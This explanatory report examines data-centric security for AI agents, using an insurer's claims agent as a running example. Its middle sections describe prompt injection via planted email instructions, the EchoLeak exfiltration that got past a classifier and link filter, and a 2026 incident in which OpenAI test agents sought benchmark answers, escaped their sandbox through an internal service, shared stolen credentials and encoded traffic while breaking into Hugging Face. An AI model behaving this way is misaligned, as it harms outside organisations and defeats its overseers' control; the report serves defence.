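# Data minimisation, segmentation and monitoring as data-centric security for AI agents

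## What data an AI agent can read, and two ways to protect it

Data-centric security is protection that stays with the data, in the form of rules about who may read a record, for what purpose, and where its contents may go next. The older approach, perimeter security, guards the boundary of a network and largely trusts whatever is inside it. The difference matters in practice for AI agents because they work inside the boundary. Organisations give them credentials to databases, documents and email, so an agent can leak what it reads without anyone having broken in. Data-centric controls limit how much an agent sees (data minimisation), divide the data so that one agent can reach only part of it (segmentation), restrict where data may go after an agent has read it, and watch access as it happens (monitoring).

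An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and this repeats until the task is finished. Most actions are tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as a database query or an instruction to send an email. The model's context is everything it is working from at a given moment, including its instructions, the data it has fetched and the results of earlier tool calls. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, contrasts agents with earlier chatbots, which used no outside data and kept nothing afterwards. The privacy concern with those chatbots was that the model might repeat what it had memorised in training, and with agents it extends to the live data they can read.

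### One claim from start to finish

A hypothetical insurer has 100,000 customers and holds 40 fields on each, including name, address, policy number, bank account, medical notes and past claims. Its AI claims agent can query the whole table, read incoming email and send replies. To handle a typical claim, the agent needs five fields for one customer: the name, policy number, type of cover, excess (the part of a loss the customer bears) and bank account for the payment.

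When a customer emails about a burst pipe, the email enters the agent's context, and the agent writes a database query to find the customer. The query itself reveals information, since it names a person and lists the columns the agent wants, and the database probably logs it. If the agent asks for every column, which is the easiest query to write, the database returns 40 values where five would do. If it also searches by surname and 60 customers share that surname, the database returns 2,400 values.

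Next the agent books a plumber through an outside firm's software. Ideally, the arguments of that tool call (the values the agent fills in) are just an address and a phone number, but if the agent judges that more detail would help, it sends the whole customer record. The agent then saves a note to memory so that it can resume the claim next week. Finally, it emails the customer that the claim has gone through, and that email may contain two or three of the values it handled along the way.

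An agent's *reach* is all the data its credentials would let it read, here 100,000 × 40, or four million values. Its *exposure* is the data that actually enters its context, which is 40 values if it fetches the full record and five at the least. Reach is 800,000 times what the claim requires, even when exposure is small, and if nothing stops the agent from running more queries, exposure can grow towards reach within a single task. Excessive reach often has an ordinary cause. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, cyber agencies from five countries give the example of a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

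*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, distinguishes between exposure, leakage and harm. Data is exposed when it is in an agent's working text, which the task may well require. It leaks when it moves across a trust boundary without authorisation. Harm occurs when, for example, an attacker reads the logs.

### Six places where agents touch data

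The customer table is only one of the places where the insurer's agent encounters sensitive data. Lahjouji and Colaco distinguish six, which they call data surfaces. They classify each surface by how it controls access and tends to leak data, so a database table and a spreadsheet with the same contents count separately.

| Surface | What is sensitive there | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | Rows, columns, query results, and the names of tables and columns | The customer table; a column named "suspected fraud" is revealing even when empty |
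| Files | Records and document contents | Repair estimates, medical reports |
| Document indexes | Passages, their numerical encodings, relevance scores | Old claim letters that the agent searches for similar cases |
| Tools and outside services | Arguments, responses, side effects | The plumber's booking system; outgoing email |
| Agent memory | Stored facts, earlier results, user history | The note about the burst pipe |
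| Messages between agents | The messages and any shared working text | A handover to a second agent that checks for fraud |

These surfaces need different protection. A database can carry permissions for particular rows and columns. A file usually has no such rules, so an agent that can open it can read all of it. Document indexes store embeddings, lists of numbers that encode the meaning of a passage, and attackers can use these to reconstruct the text. Relevance scores can also reveal whether a particular document is in the collection.

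An agent's memory differs from its other data sources. It outlasts the task, so a note about one customer's illness can resurface while the agent is handling somebody else's claim. The agent also writes to memory while working, which gives an outsider a way to plant content there for later. An organisation may also have a duty to delete what the agent has stored, and none of the controls in Lahjouji and Colaco's survey yet meets that duty.

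### Why a filter on the final answer misses most of this

With a chatbot, an organisation could enforce privacy at one point, by checking each answer before the user saw it. In the burst-pipe claim, that check would cover only the last email. By then the query is already in a log, the customer's record may be with the plumbing firm, and the note is in the agent's memory.

Lahjouji and Colaco give five reasons why the single checkpoint no longer works for agents. An agent draws on many kinds of source, passes sensitive data through intermediate steps long before it answers, keeps data from one session to the next, and often has broader permissions than the task requires. The fifth reason is that every redaction makes the agent's answers less useful, which seems to be true of filters in general. The other four are specific to agents, and all concern data that never has to appear in an answer.

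El Yagoubi and colleagues measured how much an answer filter would miss. They wrote 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each has a store of sensitive fields (median 29) and a task that needs only a few of them (median three), a proportion similar to the insurer's five out of 40. They ran the scenarios on five models and counted a leak whenever an unneeded field appeared in a final output, a message between agents or shared memory. In runs with several agents, final outputs leaked 27.2% of the time, shared memory 46.7% and messages between agents 68.8%. At least one channel leaked in 68.9% of runs. An auditor who read only the outputs would have missed the leak in 41.7% of all runs, or about 60% of the runs that leaked.

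The 68.9% figure measures failures of minimisation, and it counts an unneeded field as a leak even when the field only passes between two agents of the same organisation. In many of those runs, outsiders may have seen nothing. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones, and newer models may pass on less. But a filter on the answer cannot check the other channels, whichever model is running.

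Such a filter can miss leaks even in the answer itself. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that 82% of the leaks they detected were paraphrases and other indirect disclosures that only a language model acting as judge caught. A filter that looks for account-number formats, for example, will let through a remark that the customer is recovering from heart surgery. Lahjouji and Colaco therefore favour controls that cover the agent's whole run, above all information-flow control, which labels data and stops it from reaching forbidden destinations.

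### Prompt injection

An agent can leak data in all these ways without an attacker, by passing on more than it should. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. This is possible because the model receives both instructions and data as text in one context.

Someone could send the insurer an ordinary-looking claim with an extra line asking the agent to look up every customer on a certain street and reply with their bank details. If the agent complies, it exfiltrates the data, meaning that it sends the data to someone not entitled to it. It does all of this with its own valid credentials and email account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a similar attack, in which phishing emails contain prompts that cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

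The insurer's agent has to read incoming email because claims arrive that way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that content can inform an agent's decision without giving the agent any authority. A claimant's email can supply a policy number, for example, but cannot approve the disclosure of a neighbour's bank account. This distinction is hard to enforce in software when the model that reads the email also chooses the next action. If enforcement fails, the data the agent can access limits what an attacker can obtain, and the agent's tools determine how that data can get out.

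### From guarded networks to guarded data

Firewalls have existed since about 1987, according to *Network Firewalls*, Ingham and Forrest's history of the technology. A firewall is one or more machines on the boundary between two networks. All traffic between the networks has to pass through it, and it allows or blocks that traffic according to a policy. Its position gave perimeter security its name. Securing every machine was expensive and never finished, so many organisations chose not to secure the machines behind the firewall individually. In 1990, Bill Cheswick described the result at AT&T as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center".

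The arrangement rests on the assumption that everyone inside the firewall is trustworthy and anyone outside may be an enemy. Bellovin (1999), in *Distributed Firewalls*, argued that this assumption was failing because outsiders were getting connections to the inside and employees were working from home, outside the firewall. Bellovin proposed keeping one central policy but having every machine enforce it, recognising other machines by cryptographic certificates instead of by their place in the network.

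In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, publicised the same trend under the name de-perimeterisation. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust" for the approach that grew out of it, in which systems check every request and grant no trust based on network location. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207, is the standard account. It describes a policy decision point, which evaluates each request by the requester's identity, the state of their device and the rules for the resource. A policy enforcement point in front of the resource then opens or refuses the connection. Access lasts for one session, is limited to the least privilege the task needs, and does not automatically extend to other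 resources.

Rose and colleagues compare the trusted zone of a network to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed a single checkpoint and counts as trusted. A zero-trust design shrinks that zone by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. Firewalls are still used, and Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to run zero trust alongside perimeter defences.

Data-centric security has the same origins. One of the "commandments" that the Jericho Forum issued in 2007 is that the security attributes of data should control access to it. *Data Classification Practices*, a NIST project description (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2021), gives the aim as better protection for information regardless of where it resides or who receives it, as part of a zero-trust approach. The US CISO Council's *Federal Zero Trust Data Security Guide* (2024) also treats data as one pillar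 of zero trust and describes securing the data itself instead of the perimeter around it.

The two overlap in calling for least privilege when an agent asks for a record, but they differ once the agent has it. Suppose a planted instruction has persuaded the insurer's agent to email a stranger's bank details. When the agent queries the database, the enforcement point allows the query because the agent's identity is verified, its server is in good order, and claims agents may read customer records. The agent is also entitled to send email, so its request to the mail server is allowed too, and the data leaks. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an enforcement point cannot apply policies beyond its own location in the flow of traffic.

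A data-centric rule would attach to the bank details, such as "for paying this customer's claims, never by email", and the mail tool would have to enforce it. Zhou and Zhang argue more generally that access to a document need not include permission to send it. A zero-trust policy can include such a rule, but an organisation can also check every request carefully without having one. Conversely, a company can label and encrypt its files on a network that otherwise trusts everyone inside. Zero trust also covers printers and computing power as well as data.

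Data-centric rules depend on the organisation knowing what data it holds, and many do not. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2026), in *Data Classification Practices*, the draft guide that followed from the NIST project, demonstrate commercial tools that find and label sensitive material in documents and email. They also warn that an organisation loses control of data once it shares it with another, and that protection is more likely to continue if both sides use consistent labels. The insurer's customer table is easy to classify because its columns already have names, but the agent also reads medical reports and old claim letters, which are harder.

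## Why a guarded network boundary does not stop an authorised agent from leaking

Suppose the insurer runs its claims agent behind a well-configured firewall. A planted instruction in a customer's email could still lead the agent to send out a neighbour's bank details. The argument that the boundary cannot prevent this has four premises:

1. A boundary control allows or blocks a connection according to its origin, its destination and the credentials that come with it.
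2. The agent works inside the boundary and holds valid credentials.
3. The agent reads content that outsiders wrote, and it cannot reliably tell data from instructions.
4. The agent sends data out through permitted channels.

If all four are true, a leak can consist entirely of connections that the boundary is meant to allow, and it can look like normal work. This argument applies only to such leaks. Firewalls are still useful for blocking outsiders who have no credentials.

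### What a boundary control checks

When the claims agent emails a customer, the firewall handles a connection from the agent's server to the company's mail server, made with the agent's usual login. The origin, destination and login do not change if the email contains somebody else's bank details.

A basic firewall checks only the connection, but many organisations also scan the content of outgoing traffic, for instance for strings of digits that look like account numbers. Some also raise an alert when an unusual amount of data leaves. OpenAI lists both kinds of detection among the protections for approved connections from its research network.

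However, a scanner can miss data that leaves in a form it does not recognise. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually found there, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the investigation by the IT firm noze. The agents had encoded their traffic, so investigators could read the rest only after decoding it. Paraphrased data can also get past a scanner.

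Even a scanner that recognised all sensitive data would need a record of who may receive it. Emailing a bank account number to the account holder is harmless, but emailing it to the holder's neighbour is a leak. To distinguish the two, the scanner has to check whose number it is and whether the recipient may have it. Those are facts about the data, so a boundary product that uses them is already applying a data-centric rule.

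### The agent's place inside the boundary

An organisation could treat the agent as an outsider by putting it on a separate network, giving it a narrow account and checking each of its requests, as zero trust recommends. This limits the damage if the agent misuses its permissions, but the agent still needs access to whatever sensitive data its task requires. An agent that settles claims, for example, needs credentials that let it read customer records.

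A more basic objection is that this risk is not new, and that agents should be treated no differently from employees. Employees also work inside the boundary with valid credentials, and they leak data by accident or on purpose. Organisations accept that risk and manage it with training, contracts and audits.

An authorised agent can leak data partly because people see less of what it does. An employee who looked up every customer on a street would know they had done it, and a colleague might ask why. Lahjouji and Colaco compare a simple interface, which turns one request into one query that the user could read, with a more autonomous agent. The agent writes its own queries, chooses which sources to combine and retrieves more than it returns, and nobody inspects each step. They also cite a survey which found that developers release the great majority of data-science agents without explicit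 trust or safety mechanisms.

Agents also differ from people in how they treat what they read. A claims handler who received an email asking for the neighbours' bank details would probably refuse and might report it. An agent could treat the same text as the next step of its task.

### Instructions hidden in data

The third premise depends on the word "reliably". Developers can train models to ignore planted instructions, and can use a classifier to screen content before it reaches the model. An agent with both protections may resist nearly every attempt, and one could argue this is good enough, since employees fall for phishing emails too.

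Whether an agent resists planted instructions well enough depends on how often an attacker can try. Suppose the insurer's agent obeys one planted instruction in 100 and attempts are independent. An attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the agent obeys only one in 1,000, the chance is still almost 10%. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and a real attacker would change the wording after each failure. However, the insurer might notice the attempts and block the sender, which the calculation leaves out.

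Some agents, such as one that totals payroll figures from an internal table, may never read text from outside the company. Prompt injection is a much smaller worry for them, although an insider could still plant malicious instructions, and so could an outsider whose text gets copied into an internal document. The insurer's claims agent has to read customers' email, so it cannot avoid outside text.

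An agent can also leak data by accident, without any attacker. If it sends the plumber a customer's whole record, the boundary lets that through for the same reasons. Planted instructions matter because they let an outsider choose which data leaves and where it goes.

### Permitted ways out

The most serious challenge to the argument is a strict list of allowed destinations. If the agent's server can connect only to the customer database and the plumber's booking system, the firewall blocks any upload to an attacker's website, even if the model is completely fooled. The firewall does not have to interpret the data to do this. Where the list can be short, and nobody can use the destinations on it to pass data to an outsider, the fourth premise is false and the argument fails.

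An agent that only reads internal tables and writes internal reports can probably work under such a list, but one that searches the web or contacts new suppliers cannot, because nobody knows its destinations in advance. The claims agent is in between. It writes to thousands of customers, but the insurer could restrict each reply to the email address on file for the claim. That would stop a stranger from collecting anybody's bank details, but not an attacker with a genuine policy, because the list would permit the attacker's address even if the reply contained data the attacker should not receive.

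An allowlist can also permit more than it appears to, because an allowed service may have connections of its own. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and could itself reach the internet. They exploited flaws in that service to get online. To know what an allowlist permits, an organisation has to trace where each service on it can connect, and then where those destinations can connect.

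In response to the incident, OpenAI is narrowing outbound access from its research network to a small set of approved destinations. It also now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a controlled service that holds cached content. This seems right, because short lists of destinations are among the easiest ways to stop a leak. Some agents cannot work under such lists, but that is no reason to go without them elsewhere.

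### When a leak looks like normal work

A leak can look like normal work, although many would not. If the claims agent tried to email all four million values in the customer table, the size of the message alone should set off an alarm. Small leaks are harder to detect. An attack that fetched the full records of 60 people on one street would return 2,400 values from the database, the same number as the agent's innocent but clumsy search by surname in the earlier example. A rule based on volume would either miss the attack or also flag the search.

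Two signals could still reveal the attack. The query does not fit the task, since a claim about a burst pipe gives no reason to look up a street, and the outgoing email would contain far more personal data than usual. But a control can use these signals only if it can identify the task and the data, and a firewall ordinarily cannot identify either.

### EchoLeak

A vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on an organisation's email and documents, had all the features the argument describes. Researchers at Aim Labs found it and called it EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that they told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the researchers published in June.

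Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, a case study of the vulnerability, describes how a single crafted email allowed someone with no login to extract data remotely. Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* places it in a family of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In the usual version, planted instructions cause the assistant to look up private data and write it into the address of a link. When the user opens the link, the browser sends the data to the attacker's server as part of the request. EchoLeak extended this so that the user did not have to click on anything.

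The mail system accepted an email from a stranger, as mail systems normally do. Copilot read it along with the user's other material, which it had permission to do. The data could then leave in what looked like an ordinary web request, without anyone breaking through a network boundary. Microsoft had defences closer to the model, including a classifier that looks for planted instructions and a filter that removes links, but Reddy and Gujral recount that the attack got past both.

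Willison explains that any such theft requires a system to have access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops the theft. For an assistant whose job is to read email, the way out is usually the easiest to remove, which again supports using a strict list of allowed destinations.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the data at risk was whatever Copilot had in its context. The data Copilot could reach also mattered, because instructions in the email could influence what it looked up.

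EchoLeak had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but there is no evidence that anyone used it maliciously, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. The case shows that a widely used commercial product could leak in this way, but not how often such leaks happen. Microsoft's patch closed this route, but it is much less clear whether a vendor can close all such routes one at a time, because many products had already had a version of the same flaw.

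### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In the Hugging Face incident, unlike EchoLeak, the boundary itself failed. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had left off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity in the incident came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

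The agents were looking for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. No one had instructed them to attack anyone. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared findings and stolen credentials.

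The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. They begin well before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to an internal service that agents have taken over; they shut it down |
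| 7 July | Cyber tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and begins containment |
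| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). These failures didn't stop the agents, because each attempt took little effort and they quickly tried another.

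The agents took little customer data for an intrusion of this depth. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected to the benchmark or a related one. They also read records of search queries. The technical damage was greater. OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. In separate activity inside OpenAI's own network, agents could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

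OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in nine days after it began, 12 days after the agents regained internet access, and 23 days after the alert of 27 June. By then Hugging Face had already published its disclosure. The tools had worked at least in part, since they raised alerts in June and early July, and staff investigated both. After the first, staff judged that the test could continue. After the second, they repaired the service, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents were coordinating through it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

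Hugging Face was faster, cutting the agents off about two and a half days after they first extracted information from a production server, over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which language models sort through security alerts and pick out the real ones. But according to noze's summary of the later investigation, several tools had raised signals during the attack and nobody had put them together, because the system did not rate them as severe enough. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

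The agents in this incident had no right to anything at Hugging Face, and nobody had planted instructions for them, so it is not an example of an authorised agent leaking data. The incident instead supports the conclusion that isolation has to be much stronger. OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run inside virtual machines (simulated computers that separate it from the real one), behind two independent layers of network control, so that one flaw should no longer be enough for the code to get out. It also says that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication remain as vital as before.

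The incident also shows that data-centric controls rely on boundaries for their own protection. Rules attached to data need software to enforce them, and an intruder with administrator control of a server can often switch off or bypass that software. Encryption helps only if the intruder cannot reach the keys, and the agents in this incident were collecting credentials as they went. If the insurer labelled its bank details carefully but ran its agents on poorly isolated servers, the labels might not protect those details for long.

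Parts of the incident do fit the original argument. Some of the agents' requests to Hugging Face carried real users' credentials, which the agents had found exposed online, so a credential check alone would have let those requests through. The agents also left OpenAI's network through a service they had permission to use.

An ordinary business agent is much less likely to behave like this. In OpenAI's early experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives its customers. But the insurer cannot assume that an agent will stay inside its boundary just because nobody told it to leave.

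### Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents exploited flaws in business software Anthropic was using, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Cathedral said they had reached salary records and internal messages.

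Anthropic confirmed an intrusion but described it as limited. The data included meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages, according to AiSeek's news summary *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said the agents had not reached customers' conversations with its model Claude, its source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off the access the same day.

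Cathedral reported the flaw through Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers, partly for a bug bounty (a payment for reporting security flaws), according to AiSeek's *12時間足らずで内部システムへのアクセス経路を発見* (2026), a longer Japanese version of the same summary.

Both companies have reasons to tell the story their own way. Cathedral sells AI for cyber operations, and it had launched only that summer, with $160 million in funding and a valuation of $1.4 billion, according to OECD's *AI Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Launched with $1.4 Billion Valuation* (2026). A quick break-in at a leading AI company is good advertising for Cathedral, while Anthropic would like the intrusion to look small. Both agree that Cathedral's agents got in and read some internal business data, so that is the most dependable part of the story. The 12 hours is the time the agents took to find a way in. It doesn't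 show how long they had access or how many records they read.

Cathedral's agents were intruders, so this case does not test the argument about authorised agents either, but it is relevant to where the boundary is. An organisation that keeps its pay records and messages in other companies' software depends on that software being secure, however good its own firewall may be. By Anthropic's account, the agents did not reach the most valuable assets, the model weights and source code. That could be because Anthropic keeps these assets separate from its business systems, or because the agents stopped before they got that far.

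Similarly, once the insurer's claims agent has sent a customer's record to the plumbing firm's booking system, the insurer's firewall can no longer protect it, and anyone who breaks into the booking system can read whatever the agent sent. If the agent sent only an address and a phone number, an intruder can't steal the customer's medical notes or bank account details from that system.

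## Data minimisation: what a task needs and who decides

A plumber can repair a burst pipe without the customer's bank account number, so the insurer's agent has no reason to send it. Data minimisation applies the same reasoning to everything an agent reads, keeps or passes on. In Europe it is a legal duty as well as a security measure. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of its processing, and the UK's version has the same wording. Processing means almost any operation on data, including reading it.

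The rule also sets a lower limit, because the data must be adequate. An agent that rejects a claim without looking up the type of cover has used too little data.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidelines from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), illustrates the upper limit with an organisation that wants to know whether one employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list, which exposes everybody else on it, or get the same answer by asking the organiser about that employee. The AEPD points out that the choice is the same for a human assistant and an AI agent, since it depends on how the organisation designs the work and what instructions it gives.

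### How minimisation differs from related principles

Purpose limitation requires an organisation to have a clear purpose for using personal data and to keep to uses that people would reasonably expect. Suppose the insurer asks its agent to find customers who might buy private health cover, and the agent fetches only a customer number and a yes or no for whether medical notes exist. Customers supplied those notes to settle injury claims, so the query probably breaks purpose limitation even though it is minimal. Minimisation also depends on a specific purpose, because a vague one makes almost any data necessary. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies tend to choose broad purposes such as "improving services". It suggests instead tying minimisation to the task that the user authorised.

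Minimisation limits what an agent actually reads, within what least privilege allows it to read. The claims agent needs permission to read medical notes because some claims are for injuries. If it opens them while handling a burst pipe, it reads more than the task needs, even though its permissions are right for its job. Permissions that changed with every task would prevent this, but organisations usually assign permissions by role.

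Anonymisation removes whatever links data to a person. The insurer could replace each name with a code and give the agent the other 39 fields, but a rare illness and a postcode might still identify someone. The agent would also not need most of those fields. It does need the customer's bank account number for the payment, even though that number identifies one person. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), from the EDPB, the board of EU data-protection authorities, treats anonymisation as one of several ways to minimise data, which also include precise collection criteria and filters. The guidelines cover the collection of training data, not agents.

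Contextual integrity, a view from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that privacy means information flows in ways appropriate to its setting. Kochar and colleagues list the five elements that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. Suppose a couple with a joint policy have separated, and one of them gives the agent a new phone number for the plumber to call. The agent books the visit and copies the confirmation, including the number, to both policyholders. The repair required the number, and the agent handled no more data than it had to, so counting data fields would not reveal that it sent the number to the wrong recipient, the former partner.

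### What regulators have said about agents

*Data protection and privacy risks* is part of a report on agentic AI by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The report came out in January 2026 and is not formal guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes. The ICO says that organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day, and that they need a justifiable reason for any access they do give. It also treats connecting an agent to databases it does not need as a sign of poor implementation. On this reading, minimisation limits what an agent can read as well as what it does read, so the insurer would have to justify access to all four million values even if its agent only ever opened five of them.

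The AEPD would apply the rule to each operation within a task. When an agent answers an email, it can check the grammar without the recipient's name, and it can send the message without analysing the contents. The insurer's agent needs five fields to handle the whole claim, but no single step needs all five. Checking whether the policy covers burst pipes does not require a bank account number. The AEPD also recommends a catalogue of the organisation's data and a need-to-know policy for each use of an agent. It warns against agents that try to be effective by "brute force", using large volumes of data.

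Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU regulator for a number of global technology companies. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which draws on its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025, has a separate section on minimisation. According to Woollacott's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (2026), the DPC expects more cases involving agents. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* of 4 December 2026, it said it had been engaging with several of these technology companies about agents in the preceding weeks.

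In *Data Minimization is Imperative for the Age of AI Agents*, Frischmann and Schneier (2026) call for robust minimisation rules written for agents. They argue that existing privacy law has let companies collect as much data as possible online, because a few mindless clicks count as consent. They are mainly concerned with companies that profit from users' data. The insurer, by contrast, has little to gain from its agent reading medical notes during a plumbing claim, and may not have decided what the agent should read.

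### A formal definition

The GDPR does not explain how to work out what data is necessary. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) turns this question into a computer search for the least revealing version of a message that still gets a useful reply. The paper studies messages to chatbots, not agents.

Their software first marks the sensitive details in a message. It can then keep each detail, generalise it ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or remove it and leave a placeholder. The aim is to choose one action for every detail so as to

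maximise Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)))) ≥ γ

Here x is the original message, a is the list of actions, and τ(x; a) is the edited message. F is the model that replies, and R replaces any placeholders in the reply with the real details. Priv measures privacy, Util measures how useful the restored reply is, and γ is the lowest usefulness the user will accept.

Lahjouji and Colaco call this approach utility-first, as opposed to setting a privacy budget and taking the best answer it allows. They consider it the natural choice when a consequential decision depends on the answer. The result depends heavily on γ, which the formula cannot supply. An insurer that wants only a correct payment will need less data than one that also wants a warm, personal letter.

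Disclosures are easy to order for a single detail, since removing it is more private than generalising it, which is more private than keeping it. Whole messages are harder to compare. For example, it is unclear whether hiding a name and keeping a hospital is more private than the reverse. Zhou and colleagues had at least five people judge each of 150 pairs of messages. They trained a small model to make such comparisons, using 4,840 further pairs labelled by a larger model. The small model matched the human judgement on 71% of the pairs, and on 89% of those where people largely agreed. People agreed less strongly on more than half of the pairs, so which message is "least revealing" is partly a matter of opinion.

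The search has two stages. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to write to the insurer about a flood and work out when the 60-day limit for claims runs out. The message contains the customer's name, job, city and the date of the flood. There are three possible actions for each of these four details, so the message has 3⁴ = 81 possible versions.

1. The software tests each detail separately, leaving the others unchanged. If the reply fails both when it removes the detail and when it generalises it, it freezes that detail, which then stays in. The date would probably be frozen, because the chatbot cannot calculate the deadline without it. That leaves 27 versions.
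2. The software tries the most private remaining version. If the reply fails, it creates slightly more revealing versions, each of which relaxes one detail by one step, and tries the most private of those next. It stops at the first version that passes.

Here the first attempt would probably succeed, because the letter needs only a placeholder for the name.

### How much the search could remove

Zhou and colleagues ran the search on 315 real chatbot messages from two collections, ShareGPT and WildChat, and on 218 multiple-choice questions from the medical set MedQA and the legal set CaseHOLD. For the chatbot messages, GPT-4o judged whether the reply still covered everything the user asked for. For the multiple-choice questions, the model had to choose the right answer five times out of five. Seven of the nine models they tested appear below.

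| Model | Removed (chatbot messages) | Generalised | Kept | Removed (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1, 24B | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Exaone Deep, 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
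| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

GPT-5 needed only about one detail in 17 in its exact form, while the smallest model needed more than two thirds. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more capable models tolerate more removal, but they do not establish why. Perhaps stronger models are better at following a request when placeholders replace some of its details. Size does not fully explain the difference, since Exaone has more than four times as many parameters as the 7B Qwen model but tolerated less removal.

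The multiple-choice results probably overstate how much information can be removed. For GPT-4.1 nano, the search removed 647 of the 743 pieces of health information in the medical questions, and the model still answered correctly. A doctor could hardly diagnose anyone from what was left. The answer options may have guided the model, or it may have seen the questions in training, a possibility Zhou and colleagues raise. The chatbot results are more informative, although they come from messages chosen for being full of personal details, many of which may have been incidental to the request.

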